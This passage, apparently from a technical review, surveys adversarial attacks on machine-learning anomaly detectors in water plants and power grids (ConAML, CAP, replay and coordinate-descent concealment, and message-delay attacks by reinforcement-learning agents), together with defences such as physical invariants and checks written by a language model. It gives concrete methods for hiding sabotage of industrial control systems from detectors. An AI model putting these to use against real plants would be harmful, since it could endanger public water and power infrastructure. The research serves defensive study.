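The downstream flow F₃ can't exceed the upstream flow F₂. The other two relations are equations with a tolerance for noise, which turns each into a pair of inequalities. Li and colleagues set each tolerance at twice the largest difference in the dataset, and the testbed's managers confirmed the relations. The restriction to steady operation matters because a tank between two meters can release stored water and temporarily push the downstream flow above the upstream flow.

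An inequality restricts the attacker in a different way from an equation. If Φx ≤ b describes the limits on the true readings x, a perturbation δ is lawful when

Φδ ≤ b − Φx

The right-hand side is the slack, or how far the present readings are from the limit. Suppose the upstream meter shows 10 units and the downstream meter 8. An attacker who controls only the downstream meter can lower its reading as far as zero or raise it by up to 2. By contrast, an attacker who controlled only one of the three electric meters could not change its reading without violating the constraint. But an attacker constrained by Kirchhoff's law could ignore the true currents, while here the attacker needs to know the slack. An attacker who can't read the upstream meter has to guess how far they can safely raise the downstream reading.

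### Searching inside the limits

When the constraints are inequalities, ConAML's search starts from the original readings, which satisfy every limit, and takes a step along the gradient of the loss. If the new point satisfies every limit, the algorithm keeps it and takes another step along the gradient. If the new point breaks a limit, the algorithm returns to the last valid point and treats the broken limit as an equation, so the next step runs parallel to the boundary. If that step breaks a second limit, the algorithm treats that limit as an equation too and tries again. Once it finds a valid point, it drops the equations and goes back to unrestricted steps along the gradient.

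The two-variable problem from the power grid shows how this works. The loss is still 2x² + 2y², but the readings only have to satisfy 2x + y ≤ 2. The starting point is (0.2, 1.0), where the loss is 2.08, and no variable can change by more than 0.3 in one step.

1. A free step leads to (0.26, 1.30). There 2x + y is 1.82, so the point is valid, and the loss rises to 3.52.
2. Another free step would lead to (0.32, 1.60), where 2x + y is 2.24. The algorithm rejects it.
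3. From (0.26, 1.30), a step parallel to the boundary leads to (0.11, 1.60). There 2x + y is 1.82 again, and the loss rises to 5.14.

The parallel step uses the same rule as the attack on the grid, so it has the same flaw. The calculation above treats y as the free variable. With x free instead, step 3 would lead to (0.41, 1.00) and lower the loss to 2.34.

### The experiment with seven flow meters

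To build the operator's detector, Li and colleagues took records of normal, steady operation, removed the actuator data and added normally distributed noise to half of the records. The detector learned to separate the noisy records from the clean ones and classified 97.2% correctly. The attacker's substitute, trained on a separate half of the data, reached 96.7%. The attacker controlled two, five or all seven flow meters and tried to make noisy readings pass as normal without breaking the flow relations. The table gives the share of 1,000 noisy records that the detector caught in each case.

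| What the attacker knows | 2 meters | 5 meters | 7 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and all readings | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| All readings but not the model | 0% | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| The model but only the compromised readings | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Only the compromised readings | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.14% |

The black-box attacker in the last row evaded the detector almost every time. The search took 0.45 seconds on average with seven meters, which fits within the one-second interval between records.

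We can infer little about the safety of a water plant from these figures, because the "anomalies" were only normal readings with added noise. The experiment didn't use the 36 staged attacks in the dataset. Hiding random noise conceals nothing harmful, and the same search might be worse at hiding an overflowing tank, whose effects may appear in several sensors and persist for minutes or hours.

The choice of meters also made the flow relations easier to satisfy. The attacker controlled F₂ and F₃ in the two-meter case, F₄ and the four reverse osmosis flows in the five-meter case, and all seven flows in the seven-meter case. In each case, no relation combined meters the attacker controlled with meters they didn't. The experiment therefore didn't test the harder case where the attacker must keep a false reading consistent with a true one from a meter they can't read or alter.

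Li and colleagues also found that an attacker with full knowledge injected about three-quarters less error than one who ignored the constraints. On the grid the reduction was at most 41%, and they attribute the larger reduction at the water plant to the strict relations among the flow meters. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker with two meters faced a single inequality, which leaves half of all directions free, and still injected 77% less error. Much of the difference is probably due to the search taking small steps and stopping at the first success.

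#### Why did the better-informed attacker do worse?

The strangest figure in the table is the 89.3% detection rate for an attacker who could read every sensor but didn't know the model, a scenario that Li and colleagues call gray-box1. The black-box attacker knew less but was caught only 1.14% of the time. The grid experiment showed a milder version of the same pattern.

Li and colleagues don't explain this figure. They say in general that more meters bring more complex constraints, but the attacker with full knowledge faced the same constraints with seven meters, and the detector caught it in only 2% of cases. Measurements that satisfied the constraints and evaded the detector therefore existed, but the gray-box1 search failed to find them.

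As on the grid, the most likely cause is that a perturbation that barely fools the substitute model on one complete record transfers less well to the operator's detector than one that works across many plausible records.

The black-box search also makes more attempts. It repeats the single-record search for each set of plausible readings and carries the perturbation forward, while the gray-box1 attacker gets one run with a fixed number of steps. If that run often ended before it fooled even the substitute, more steps might remove most of the anomaly. Counting how often each attack fooled the substitute could separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report that figure.

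With seven meters, the black-box attacker's injected error was about half the size of the gray-box1 attacker's, which makes its low detection rates less impressive. Some of the black-box attacks may have worked by moving the readings back towards normal, since the detector was designed to detect noise and cancelling part of that noise is an easy way to evade it.

### Rule checkers in front of the detector

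Real plants often have many more rules than the three flow relations. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses SWaT and the water distribution testbed WADI to study attacks that must get past both a rule checker and a learned detector. The detector is a neural network that raises an alarm when its prediction errors accumulate.

Adversarial noise reduced the detector's accuracy significantly, but the rule checkers caught 88.12% of these attacks. On the attacks that passed the rules, the detector's accuracy rose to 86.11%. Most of the noise that fooled the detector evidently did so by producing readings that broke a rule.

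The researchers then used a genetic algorithm to replace the attacks that the rule checkers had caught. It keeps a pool of candidates, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and discards the rest. It needs no gradient, so it suits rules such as "a stopped pump moves no water", which a set of readings either satisfies or breaks. The figure of 88.12% therefore shows only how well the rules stop an attacker who doesn't account for them when searching for attacks.

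### Putting a price on each violation

ConAML handles only linear relations and must satisfy the constraints at every step of its search. Constrained Adversarial Perturbation (CAP), a method by Nishad and colleagues, handles any differentiable relation. It also lets the search pass through readings that violate the constraints, but penalizes every violation.

The classifier f gives a positive score for one label and a negative score for the other. With the true label y written as +1 or −1, the classification is correct when y·f(x) is positive. The attacker looks for the smallest universal perturbation for a set of samples xᵢ:

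minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to g(xᵢ + δ) ≤ b and y·f(xᵢ + δ) ≤ c for every i

The number c is slightly below zero, so the second condition requires the classifier to be wrong.

A simple way to enforce such conditions is to add a penalty for breaking them. Suppose there is one reading and the classifier errs once the perturbation δ reaches 1. The attacker could minimise ½δ² + ½ρ(1 − δ)², where ρ sets the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at δ = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 for ρ = 1 and 0.9 for ρ = 9. The perturbation falls short of 1 for any finite ρ, and very large penalties make the search unstable.

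The augmented Lagrangian solves this problem by adding a second term with an adjustable price λ, called a multiplier:

½δ² + λ(1 − δ) + ½ρ(1 − δ)²

The minimum is now at δ = (λ + ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ fixed at 1 and λ starting at 0, δ is 0.5. The condition is short by 0.5, so λ increases by ρ times that shortfall, to 0.5, which moves the minimum to 0.75. The next update raises λ to 0.75 and δ to 0.875, and δ approaches 1 without any increase in ρ.

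CAP does this for every constraint and every sample at once, with a separate λ and ρ for each. It measures a violation as

ζ = max{g(xᵢ + δ) − b, −λ/ρ}

If the readings break the limit, ζ is positive and λ rises. If they satisfy it with enough room to spare, ζ equals −λ/ρ and the update returns λ to zero, so a limit that plays no part stops affecting the search. Each round then has three steps:

1. Move δ a small distance in the direction that lowers the combined objective.
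2. Add ρζ to each λ, including the ones that belong to the requirement that the classifier err.
3. Every few rounds, multiply ρ by a fixed factor wherever a condition is still broken, up to a cap.

After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever δ had the highest success rate along the way.

Nishad and colleagues computed universal perturbations from up to 400 samples and tested them on 3,000 others. They limited each perturbation's size to 0.4, less than a tenth of the average length of a sample in either dataset. The table gives the share of test samples on which the perturbation both fooled the classifier and satisfied the constraint.

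| Attack | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| ConAML | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Universal perturbation without constraints | 0% | 0% |

CAP took about 3 seconds on each dataset, while ConAML took more than 400. ConAML processes the samples one at a time, and Nishad and colleagues observe that different samples often change the perturbation in conflicting directions. CAP adds up their effects before each step, which also lets a graphics processor handle all the samples in parallel.

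CAP succeeds far more often when it computes a separate perturbation for each sample, as it did in the comparison with ordinary PGD. In a longer run of that experiment, CAP reached 90% on SWaT and 29% on WADI. A genetic algorithm with a large pool of candidates reached 90% and 28%, although each of its steps took about a hundred times as long. Two such different methods are unlikely to reach such similar rates by chance. The size limit and the constraint probably determine how many samples any method can attack successfully, in which case a better search would add little.

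### What a learned constraint leaves out

To estimate the constraint for SWaT and WADI, Nishad and colleagues put the normal records into a matrix X, one record per row, and looked for a vector c with Xc ≈ 0. Such vectors form the null space of the data, and each describes a linear relation that all the records satisfy. For example, if three electric meters give the records (10, 6, 4), (12, 7, 5) and (8, 5, 3) in amperes, then c is (1, −1, −1) or a multiple of it, so the method recovers Kirchhoff's current law without a circuit diagram.

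On both testbeds, the product of c with a record was about 0.01 on average for normal data. For anomalous data it was 0.17 on SWaT and 0.23 on WADI. The vector therefore captures something real about normal operation. But the constraint that Nishad and colleagues built from it is much weaker than the physics of a water plant:

(x + δ)ᵀc ≤ mean + standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the products for normal records. The limit catches errors in only one direction. For the electric meters, it would reject a feed that is too large for its branches but accept one that is too small. Readings of 10, 8 and 4 amperes give a product of −2, well below the limit, although the branches carry 2 amperes more than the feed supplies. Reversing the sign of c would catch this error but miss the opposite one.

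The whole plant also has only one such inequality. Nishad and colleagues suggest using the sum of the null-space vectors as c, which merges many relations into one. An attacker can then break two relations in opposite directions and leave the sum unchanged.

Not every vector in the null space describes a law. If a pump never ran while the plant recorded its normal data, its column contains only zeros, and the null space will include the relation "this pump is off". Nijsse and colleagues found six actuators in SWaT that never changed state. They also found that some chemical sensors drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal days and the attack days, because reagents ran out and probes got dirty. A relation that holds one week may therefore fail the next without any attack.

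CAP adds continuous amounts to all 51 values, including the states of pumps and valves, which can take only a few discrete values. The learned constraint therefore allows a pump to be 7% on. In these results, "lawful" means only that an example satisfies one estimated inequality, and a plant's operator might reject many of the successful examples at a glance.

#### Success here means a false alarm

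Nishad and colleagues perturbed only normal samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a successful attack makes the detector raise a false alarm. Concealing an anomaly would require making the detector label an anomalous sample as normal, and these results don't show how often CAP could do that.

False alarms can lead an operator to stop the plant or, after enough of them, to ignore the detector. But an attacker who wants an alarm has much less reason to obey physical law, since readings that break a rule would set off the rule checker instead. Obeying the constraint helps mainly if the attacker wants to discredit the learned detector specifically, or wants an alarm that the operator can't trace to an obviously faulty sensor. The constrained attack would be more useful for concealment, where a single broken rule can expose the attack.

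### Do the constraints protect the plant?

The same relations that restrict an attacker can also serve as a defence. An invariant is a relation among sensors and actuators that holds in normal operation and that a simple rule can check. Nijsse and colleagues use two kinds. One links an actuator to a flow, so that a running pump moves roughly its usual amount of water and a stopped pump moves none. The other is a mass balance for a tank. If the tank has cross-section S, its level L changes over a short interval Δt by

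ΔL = (Δt/S) · (total inflow − total outflow)

One staged attack on SWaT lowered a tank's reported level while the flow meters showed the tank filling. Each reading may look normal on its own, but together they violate the tank's mass balance.

Such rules miss many attacks. Nijsse and colleagues cite an audit by Cho and colleagues in which invariants mined from SWaT data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The rest either affected stages that lacked the necessary meters or changed the process by less than its normal fluctuations.

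Nijsse and colleagues obtained similar results with their own rules. They grouped the attacks into 35 periods and counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its records broke at least one rule. Five rules covered 12 of the 35, while nine rules covered 20, with only 0.36% of normal records breaking any of the nine. The researchers chose the larger set after the smaller one had missed a ten-hour attack on the ultrafiltration stage, so the second result partly reflects knowledge of the test data. The larger set also raised the share of attack records that belong to covered attacks from 10% to 82%, but the ultrafiltration attack alone accounts for about two-thirds of all attack records.

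How many attacks the rules cover depends mostly on where the meters are. On WADI, the miner found no reliable mass balance because consumers' water use isn't metered, and the remaining rules covered 3 of 14 attacks. On a testbed built around a boiler and a steam turbine, the miner found only three weak balances, and the check accepted everything, including fabricated data.

The attackers in these recordings had made no effort to satisfy the rules. Nijsse and colleagues also tested an attacker who did, this time to corrupt the training of a detector shared by several plants. The attacker submitted doctored training data so that the detector would learn to treat certain attacks as normal, and a rule check screened each batch first. With nine rules, 3 of 60 batches containing recorded attacks passed. After the attacker made small changes to the sensor readings to make the batches satisfy the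 rules, leaving the pump and valve states unchanged, 38 of 60 passed.

This result carries over only partly to an attack on a running plant. The attacker could alter every continuous reading and had no deadline, whereas an intruder in a plant may reach only a few sensors and has about a second to act. Some of the altered data were absurd. In one batch, a flow meter showed −62 cubic metres an hour, which is more than fifty times the plant's output and in the wrong direction. A rule that flows can't be negative would have caught it. Each such rule takes the defender little effort and removes some of the attacker's options.

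#### Checks written by a language model

Writing good rules takes an engineer's time at every plant, and data-mining programs tend to find only the kinds of rules they were programmed to look for. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) uses a large language model to write the rules instead. The model receives a short description of the plant, including its tanks, pumps and control rules, and proposes relations that should hold. Software tools fit the unknown constants, such as the area of a tank, to normal data and report how often each relation would raise a false alarm. The model revises its proposals and submits a final set of about twenty. It is not used once the detector is running.

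The researchers tested the method on BATADAL, a simulated city water network in which most attackers hide their actions by replaying old readings or shifting current ones. With the stronger of two language models, the physical checks scored an F₁ of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. Nearly all of the gain came from higher recall (0.874 versus 0.349). On the four attacks that were successfully concealed, the physical checks kept the alarm on for 82% to 99% of each attack, while no conventional detector did so for more than 36% of any attack.

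Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference. Daily demand and pump switching cause large swings in a water network, and a detector trained on all the readings together learns to tolerate swings of that size. The pressure that a pump adds at a given flow varies far less, so a false reading that is small compared with the daily swings can still be very large compared with the normal variation in that pressure.

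Testing against data mattered more than the plant description. The F₁ score fell by 0.28 when the model wrote its checks from the description alone, but was still 0.858 when it had the data with only anonymous signal names. General knowledge of pumps and tanks was evidently enough to suggest which relations to look for, but their tolerances had to come from the plant's data.

One attack went largely undetected, with the alarm on for only 19% of its duration. It altered a tank level on its way to a controller while the level reported to the operators stayed within its normal range. The benchmark also contains no attacker who knew of these checks and adapted to them. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that such an attacker would have to forge every reading in each relation that the attack disturbs, and that because the relations overlap, the forgery would have to extend well beyond the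 component under attack. If so, the protection depends on how many of the sensors involved the attacker can reach.

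## Water distribution: hiding a disturbance with a few sensors

To hide an attack from a detector that has learned how a plant's sensor readings relate, the attacker must forge enough readings to keep the whole set plausible. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) measured how many that takes in two water networks. An attacker who knew the detector fully could suppress most of its alarms by altering the readings of four of 82 sensors.

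### Detection by reconstruction

The detector in these experiments, which Taormina and Galelli published in 2018, uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce the readings it is given. Engineers train it only on data from normal operation, so they don't need recordings of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant. After training, the network reproduces familiar combinations of readings closely and unfamiliar ones poorly.

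Write dᵢ for the difference between reading i and its reconstruction. With n sensors, the detector computes the mean squared error

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

The threshold θ is the 99.5th percentile of ε on the training data, so 0.5% of normal records exceed it. To avoid an alarm at every such record, the detector averages ε over a window of recent time steps and raises an alarm only when this average exceeds θ.

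Averaging over many sensors can hide a single bad reading. Suppose a plant has 10 sensors, each with a squared error of 0.01 in normal operation, and θ is 0.02. If one reading is off by 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 and the mean is (9 × 0.01 + 0.25)/10 = 0.034, which is high enough to trigger the alarm. In a plant with 82 sensors, the same bad reading gives a mean of (81 × 0.01 + 0.25)/82 = 0.013, which is below the threshold. The reading would have to be off by more than 0.91 to push the mean over it. Averaging over a time window can also hide a brief disturbance. An error of 1 in the larger plant raises ε to 0.022, but with a window of 60 seconds and one record per second, the alarm would sound only after about 50 seconds.

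The example leaves out that each output of an autoencoder depends on many inputs. A false reading can therefore also worsen the reconstruction of true ones, so an attacker who forges readings carelessly risks detection.

### The two networks and the attacker's limits

BATADAL, the simulated city network, has 43 variables covering tank levels, pressures, flows and the states of pumps and valves. Its data consist of a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The published attack recordings already contained forged readings, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without concealment, recording data every 15 minutes. The other dataset comes from WADI, a physical testbed with two elevated reservoirs and six consumer tanks. The researchers used 82 of its sensors, which report every second, and recordings of 14 normal days and 15 attacks. Without concealment, the detector's recall was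 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

The attacker's task is the constrained problem with the direction reversed. Instead of raising a classifier's loss, the attacker lowers the detector's error:

minimise (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))² over δ, with δᵢ = 0 for every sensor out of reach

Here x̂ is the detector's reconstruction of the altered readings. Any δ that brings the error below θ will do.

Some attackers in the study could read and alter every sensor. Others could read every sensor but alter only a few, as when someone taps the whole network but has broken into a single pumping station. The most restricted attackers could neither read nor alter anything outside the station they had broken into. For the attacker's best case, the researchers chose the few sensors that an unrestricted attack had changed most often during the same disturbance. For a more realistic case, they chose the sensors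 that report to one controller.

### Three ways to forge the readings

The simplest method is a replay attack, in which the attacker records normal readings and sends them again at the same hour on a later day. It requires no knowledge of the plant's physics or the detector.

In the second method, a white-box attacker finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps the one that lowers ε the most. The attacker repeats this with the next sensor until ε falls below θ or the permitted attempts run out. This is coordinate descent, a search that changes one variable at a time.

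The 82-sensor example shows why changing a few readings can be enough. If a disturbance gives four readings an error of 0.6 each, ε is 0.027 and the alarm sounds. Restoring one reading to its usual squared error of 0.01 lowers ε to 0.023, and restoring a second lowers it to 0.019. The search stops there, with two readings still off by 0.6.

The third method needs no access to the detector. The attacker trains their own autoencoder on recorded normal readings, then passes the anomalous readings through it and sends the output instead. Because this network has also learned to reproduce normal operation, the operator's detector tends to classify its output as normal. A further step corrects obviously impossible outputs, for example by rounding each pump's state to on or off and setting a stopped pump's speed to zero.

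### How many sensors are enough?

The table gives the detector's recall when the attacker could read everything and alter the best-case sensors.

| Network and sensors altered | Replay | Coordinate descent | Attacker's autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (0.60 without concealment) | | | |
| all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
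| WADI (0.68 without concealment) | | | |
| all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

A full replay hid nearly everything because the detector received only normal readings. A partial replay often made the attack easier to detect than no concealment. For example, an attacker might replay yesterday's zero flow from a pump that was off, while today's true readings show the tank it feeds filling. The combination is abnormal even though each reading is normal by itself.

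Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. This threshold is roughly right for BATADAL but too strong for WADI, where recall rose only when the attacker replayed between 15 and 60 of the 82 sensors. Replaying 70 sensors (85%) lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying four lowered it to 0.44. Even on BATADAL, replaying only the sensors of one controller lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36. Replay probably works when the replayed readings belong together and have few strong links to the rest, which would explain these results better than a fixed percentage does.

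The study's best-known result is the fall from 0.68 to 0.12 with four WADI sensors. The attacker in that case was strong, with full knowledge of the detector and control of the four most useful sensors for each disturbance. An attacker limited to the sensors of one WADI controller also reached 0.12 by coordinate descent, but WADI has only three controllers, so one of them may handle many sensors. With the autoencoder method, the same access gave 0.36, or 0.45 if the attacker also couldn't read the other sensors. The corresponding figures for BATADAL were 0.34 and 0.39.

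Recall is also calculated over time steps here, and an operator might need only one alarm to start investigating. A recall of 0.12 could mean that the detector missed most disturbances completely, or that it caught many of them briefly. The difference would matter a great deal to operators, but it can't be determined from the averages.

The attacker's autoencoder did slightly better on WADI with four sensors than with all 82. A likely reason is that it changes every reading it handles, so it adds small errors even to readings that were already normal. Training on less data also helped the attacker on WADI. The detector's recall fell from 0.31 to 0.24 when the attacker used a quarter of the normal data. Erba and colleagues attribute this to the testbed's small and repetitive layout. For an attacker with only 5% of the data, or 16 hours of recordings, the paper reports a recall of 0.24 in one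 place and 0.50 in another.

Both methods were fast enough for BATADAL's 15-minute interval. On WADI, the autoencoder took 5 milliseconds per record. Coordinate descent took 0.60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some searches probably took longer than WADI's one-second interval.

### Other detectors, and a test on a running plant

To test whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't know what type of network the detector uses, Erba and colleagues rebuilt two other published detectors and ran them on the readings that the attacker's autoencoder had produced for BATADAL. One used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence of readings step by step, and the other used a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the sequence. With all 43 variables altered, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the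 convolutional network. With only four altered, it fell to 0.38 for the LSTM and 0.50 for the convolutional network. The attack transfers because it makes the readings resemble normal operation rather than exploiting weaknesses specific to one model.

The researchers also installed the autoencoder detector on the WADI testbed and ran it live on readings taken from 62 sensors every ten seconds. They disturbed the process five times by manipulating its actuators, for 1 to 22 minutes each time. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when they were not concealed, and none when they were concealed with either coordinate descent or the attacker's autoencoder. It had raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation beforehand.

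The physical process and the detector were real in this test, but the researchers altered the readings in software instead of intercepting them on the network. The attacker could also change every sensor's reading. The live test therefore confirms that the computation is fast enough for a real plant, but the results for four sensors come entirely from recorded data.

### What if nobody checks the physics?

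These figures show only that the forged readings passed a particular detector, not whether they were physically possible. In Li and colleagues' power grid experiment, more than 90% of the examples produced by the autoencoder method broke the circuit laws. That is compatible with the water results because an autoencoder learns approximate relations. Readings that follow those relations may pass another autoencoder that tolerates errors of similar size, but a grid's residual test checks exact equations with a tight tolerance. The water experiments had no comparable check before the detector.

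Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, asked how implausible a signal could be and still escape detection. They replaced the sensor readings in recorded attacks with signals an attacker could prepare in advance from old data. The crudest signal held each sensor at its long-term average. The second was random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the true signal, so a tank's level might jump up and down from one second to the next. The third was a replay of earlier readings.

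They tested four published detectors, none of which relies on an engineer's model of the plant:

- PASAD, by Aoudi and colleagues, follows one sensor. It converts each stretch of readings into a point and measures how far the point lies from the centre of the normal ones.
- A detector by Feng and colleagues mines rules from normal data that link sensors and actuators, and raises an alarm when the readings break a rule.
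- A detector by Urbina and colleagues predicts one sensor's next reading from its previous ones and adds up the prediction errors.
- A detector by Chen and colleagues uses a support vector machine (SVM), a model that learns a boundary between classes of data. Its input consists of three sensor readings together with the same three sensors' readings 100 time steps later.

The table gives recall when the attacker could replace every reading that the detector used.

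| Detector | No concealment | Constant | Random noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mined rules | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prediction from past readings | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

PASAD missed the constant signal because a signal stuck at the average lies close to the centre of normal operation. The prediction-based detector missed it because a value that never changes is easy to predict. Random noise at full strength triggered that detector, but halving the noise's standard deviation lowered recall to 0.005. Real water pressure wouldn't stay constant or vary like this noise.

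Many of the detector's mined rules apply only when something happens, such as a valve opening, so holding the readings constant never triggers them. With random noise, the false actuator states did trigger rules, so the researchers reported states that don't exist, such as a fractional value for a pump that can only be on or off. No rule covered these states, so none was broken, and recall dropped to 0.05. Holding just 4 of the 43 variables constant was enough to lower recall to 0.01.

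Erba and Tippenhauer point out that an operator looking at a screen would quickly notice most of these signals. A few simple rules would also detect most of them, for example that a pump is either on or off and that a tank's level can't stay flat while water flows in. Conservation of water restricts an attacker only if something in the plant compares the inflow with the level. Attacks that satisfy every physical relation may therefore be more elaborate than necessary to evade some detectors.

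#### Why the SVM resisted

To find out why the constant and the noise failed against the SVM, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it with parts of its input missing. When they removed the later readings, so that the model could compare sensors but not times, holding each sensor at its median lowered recall to zero. When they kept both times but only one sensor, every forged signal succeeded. A version they trained on normal data alone was as robust as the original, so the protection came from checking relations across sensors and across time together, not from having seen attacks. One sensor may well show the same value twice, or three sensors a plausible combination at one moment, but three sensors that all show average values and haven't moved after 100 steps are probably much rarer.

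The result is encouraging but narrow. The SVM's data came from a simulator with only three sensors. Replaying readings from two of them lowered recall only to 0.77, but replaying all three defeated the SVM completely. The researchers didn't test an attacker who uses the SVM, or a substitute model, to search for readings that escape detection.

The evidence against the other detectors also has limits. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the rule-mining and prediction-based detectors from their descriptions, and they couldn't reproduce the rule miner's published results on SWaT or WADI. They tested it on BATADAL instead, where it performed comparably. All the forged signals were edits to recorded or simulated data.

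Some of the forgeries might be caught by adding a lower threshold that flags unusually small errors. With a constant signal, PASAD's distance score fell almost to zero during a long attack, and in one WADI attack the attacker's autoencoder also brought the detector's error close to zero. Liu, Wu and Liu caught synthetic grid readings in a similar way, by treating unusually low noise as suspicious. A lower threshold would do little against coordinate descent, which stops just below the upper one. It could also raise false alarms, since a quiet night in a water network may produce very low errors.

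The other obvious remedy is to check specific physical relations, as Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did for BATADAL with checks written by a language model. A coordinate descent attack aimed at such checks would test them harder than the attacks in that benchmark do.

### Leaving the sensor readings alone

An attacker can also hide a disturbance by changing what the detector predicts. Zizzo and colleagues demonstrated this on the first stage of SWaT, where a valve fills a tank and two pumps drain it. Their detector adds up an LSTM network's errors in predicting the tank's level and inflow. With r for the error at a given moment, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of errors in normal operation, the running sum for high readings is

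Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + max(0, r − μ − σ)

Errors within one standard deviation of the mean add nothing to the sum, but a larger error that persists eventually pushes it over the threshold. A second sum does the same for low readings. On the recorded data, the detector caught attempts to overflow the tank, burst a pipe and run the tank dry.

To hide the overflow, the attacker left both sensor readings unchanged and altered the reported states of the valve and pumps. The attacker searched for false states that would make the network predict the rising water that the sensors showed. Both running sums stayed below their thresholds throughout the attack. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and also knew how the process would evolve, which Zizzo and colleagues found crucial for staying hidden. When the attacker stopped, the reported states jumped back to their true values, which made the prediction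 error spike.

The search put no physical restriction on the false actuator states. A rule that compares a pump's reported state with its flow might have exposed them, if the plant had a meter in the right place. The experiment used recorded data, so no operator could react and the tank's behaviour couldn't change in response.

#### Changing only the timing

A newer attack delays some messages without changing their contents. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) delay messages between a controller and its sensors and valves in a plant that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third. This changes the process itself, whereas the attack on network observations in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* deceives only the detector. If the command to close a valve arrives late, slightly too much liquid flows in. The level sensor correctly reports the resulting level, which is wrong for the recipe,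 so a check on the balance of liquid finds no false reading.

Two agents, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a numerical reward, carry out the attack. One chooses when to interfere and for how long, and the other chooses which message to delay. Their shared reward is

R = αD + β(1 − C)

where D measures the disturbance to the process, C measures how detectable the action is, and α and β set the balance between them. The researchers trained the agents in simulation and then tested them on a physical testbed with industrial controllers, pumps and valves. A cautious version of the attack made the process miss its set points by about 3% over 100 runs, and an aggressive version by about 9%. Unlike a drop in recall, these figures measure an effect on the product.

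Pasikhani and colleagues tested the attack against five neural network detectors. Recall ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 when an attacker delayed messages at random, and was about 0.70 against the trained agents when they had no knowledge of the detector. The cautious version reduced recall to between 0.28 and 0.37 with partial knowledge, and to 0.001 or less with full knowledge.

The comparison with random delays probably overstates what the agents achieved without knowledge of the detector. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also fell, from at least 0.82 to about 0.51, whereas an attack that only hides itself should lower recall without creating many false alarms. For the final tests, the researchers used new detectors and changed the plant's behaviour to see whether the agents still worked in unfamiliar conditions. Those changes may also have made the detectors less accurate, which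 may explain some of the drop in recall.

Adversarial training improved detection moderately. Erba and colleagues had argued that it doesn't apply to reconstruction-based detectors, which learn only from normal data, but Pasikhani and colleagues could retrain their detectors on the agents' attacks. Against the aggressive attack without knowledge of the detector, F₁ scores rose by 9% to 14% from about 0.59. Even if these gains are percentage points rather than relative increases, every detector stayed below 0.73.

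The tests did not include detectors based on invariants. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest adding rules to the controller that limit the lag between a command and the process's response. Such rules would directly check the lag, which this attack changes. The plant determines how tight this limit can be. In mixing, dosing and filtration, ordinary variation can mask a small delay, while in fast motion control or a safety loop, a delay of a few milliseconds may reveal the attack.

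## Learned controllers: how a sensor error grows or dies in the loop

Unlike a detector, a controller acts on its sensor readings, so a false reading, such as a wrong glucose value in an insulin system or a false lane line in a car, disturbs the process directly. Whether the resulting error shrinks or grows depends on the process and on how strongly the controller responds to its sensors. For a simple loop, we can calculate both effects by hand.

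### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Let x(t) be how far a process is from its target at step t, such as the height of a tank's level above its set point. The controller sends a command u(t), based on a reading with a sensor error d(t):

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), with u(t) = −k·(x(t) + d(t))

The number a describes what the process does without control. With a = 0.9 a deviation shrinks by 10% per step, and with a = 1.2 it grows by 20%. The positive numbers b and k give the effect of a command on the process and the strength of the controller's response to a reading. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

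x(t+1) = q·x(t) − b·k·d(t), with q = a − b·k

Here q is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step of control. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

x(t) = qᵗ·x(0) − b·k·[d(t−1) + q·d(t−2) + q²·d(t−3) + …]

Every past error still counts, but the loop has multiplied it by q once for each step since. If |q| is below 1, the starting deviation fades. If no error is larger than ε, the bracket can't exceed ε(1 + |q| + |q|² + …), which adds up to ε/(1 − |q|). In the long run, the deviation is therefore at most

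b·k·ε / (1 − |a − b·k|)

With b = 1, k = 0.5 and a = 0.9, q is 0.4 and the bound is 0.5ε/0.6, or 0.83ε. If a is 1.2 instead, q is 0.7 and the bound is 0.5ε/0.3, or 1.67ε. With the same controller, the same sensor error can do twice as much harm in the second process, which moves away from its target without control.

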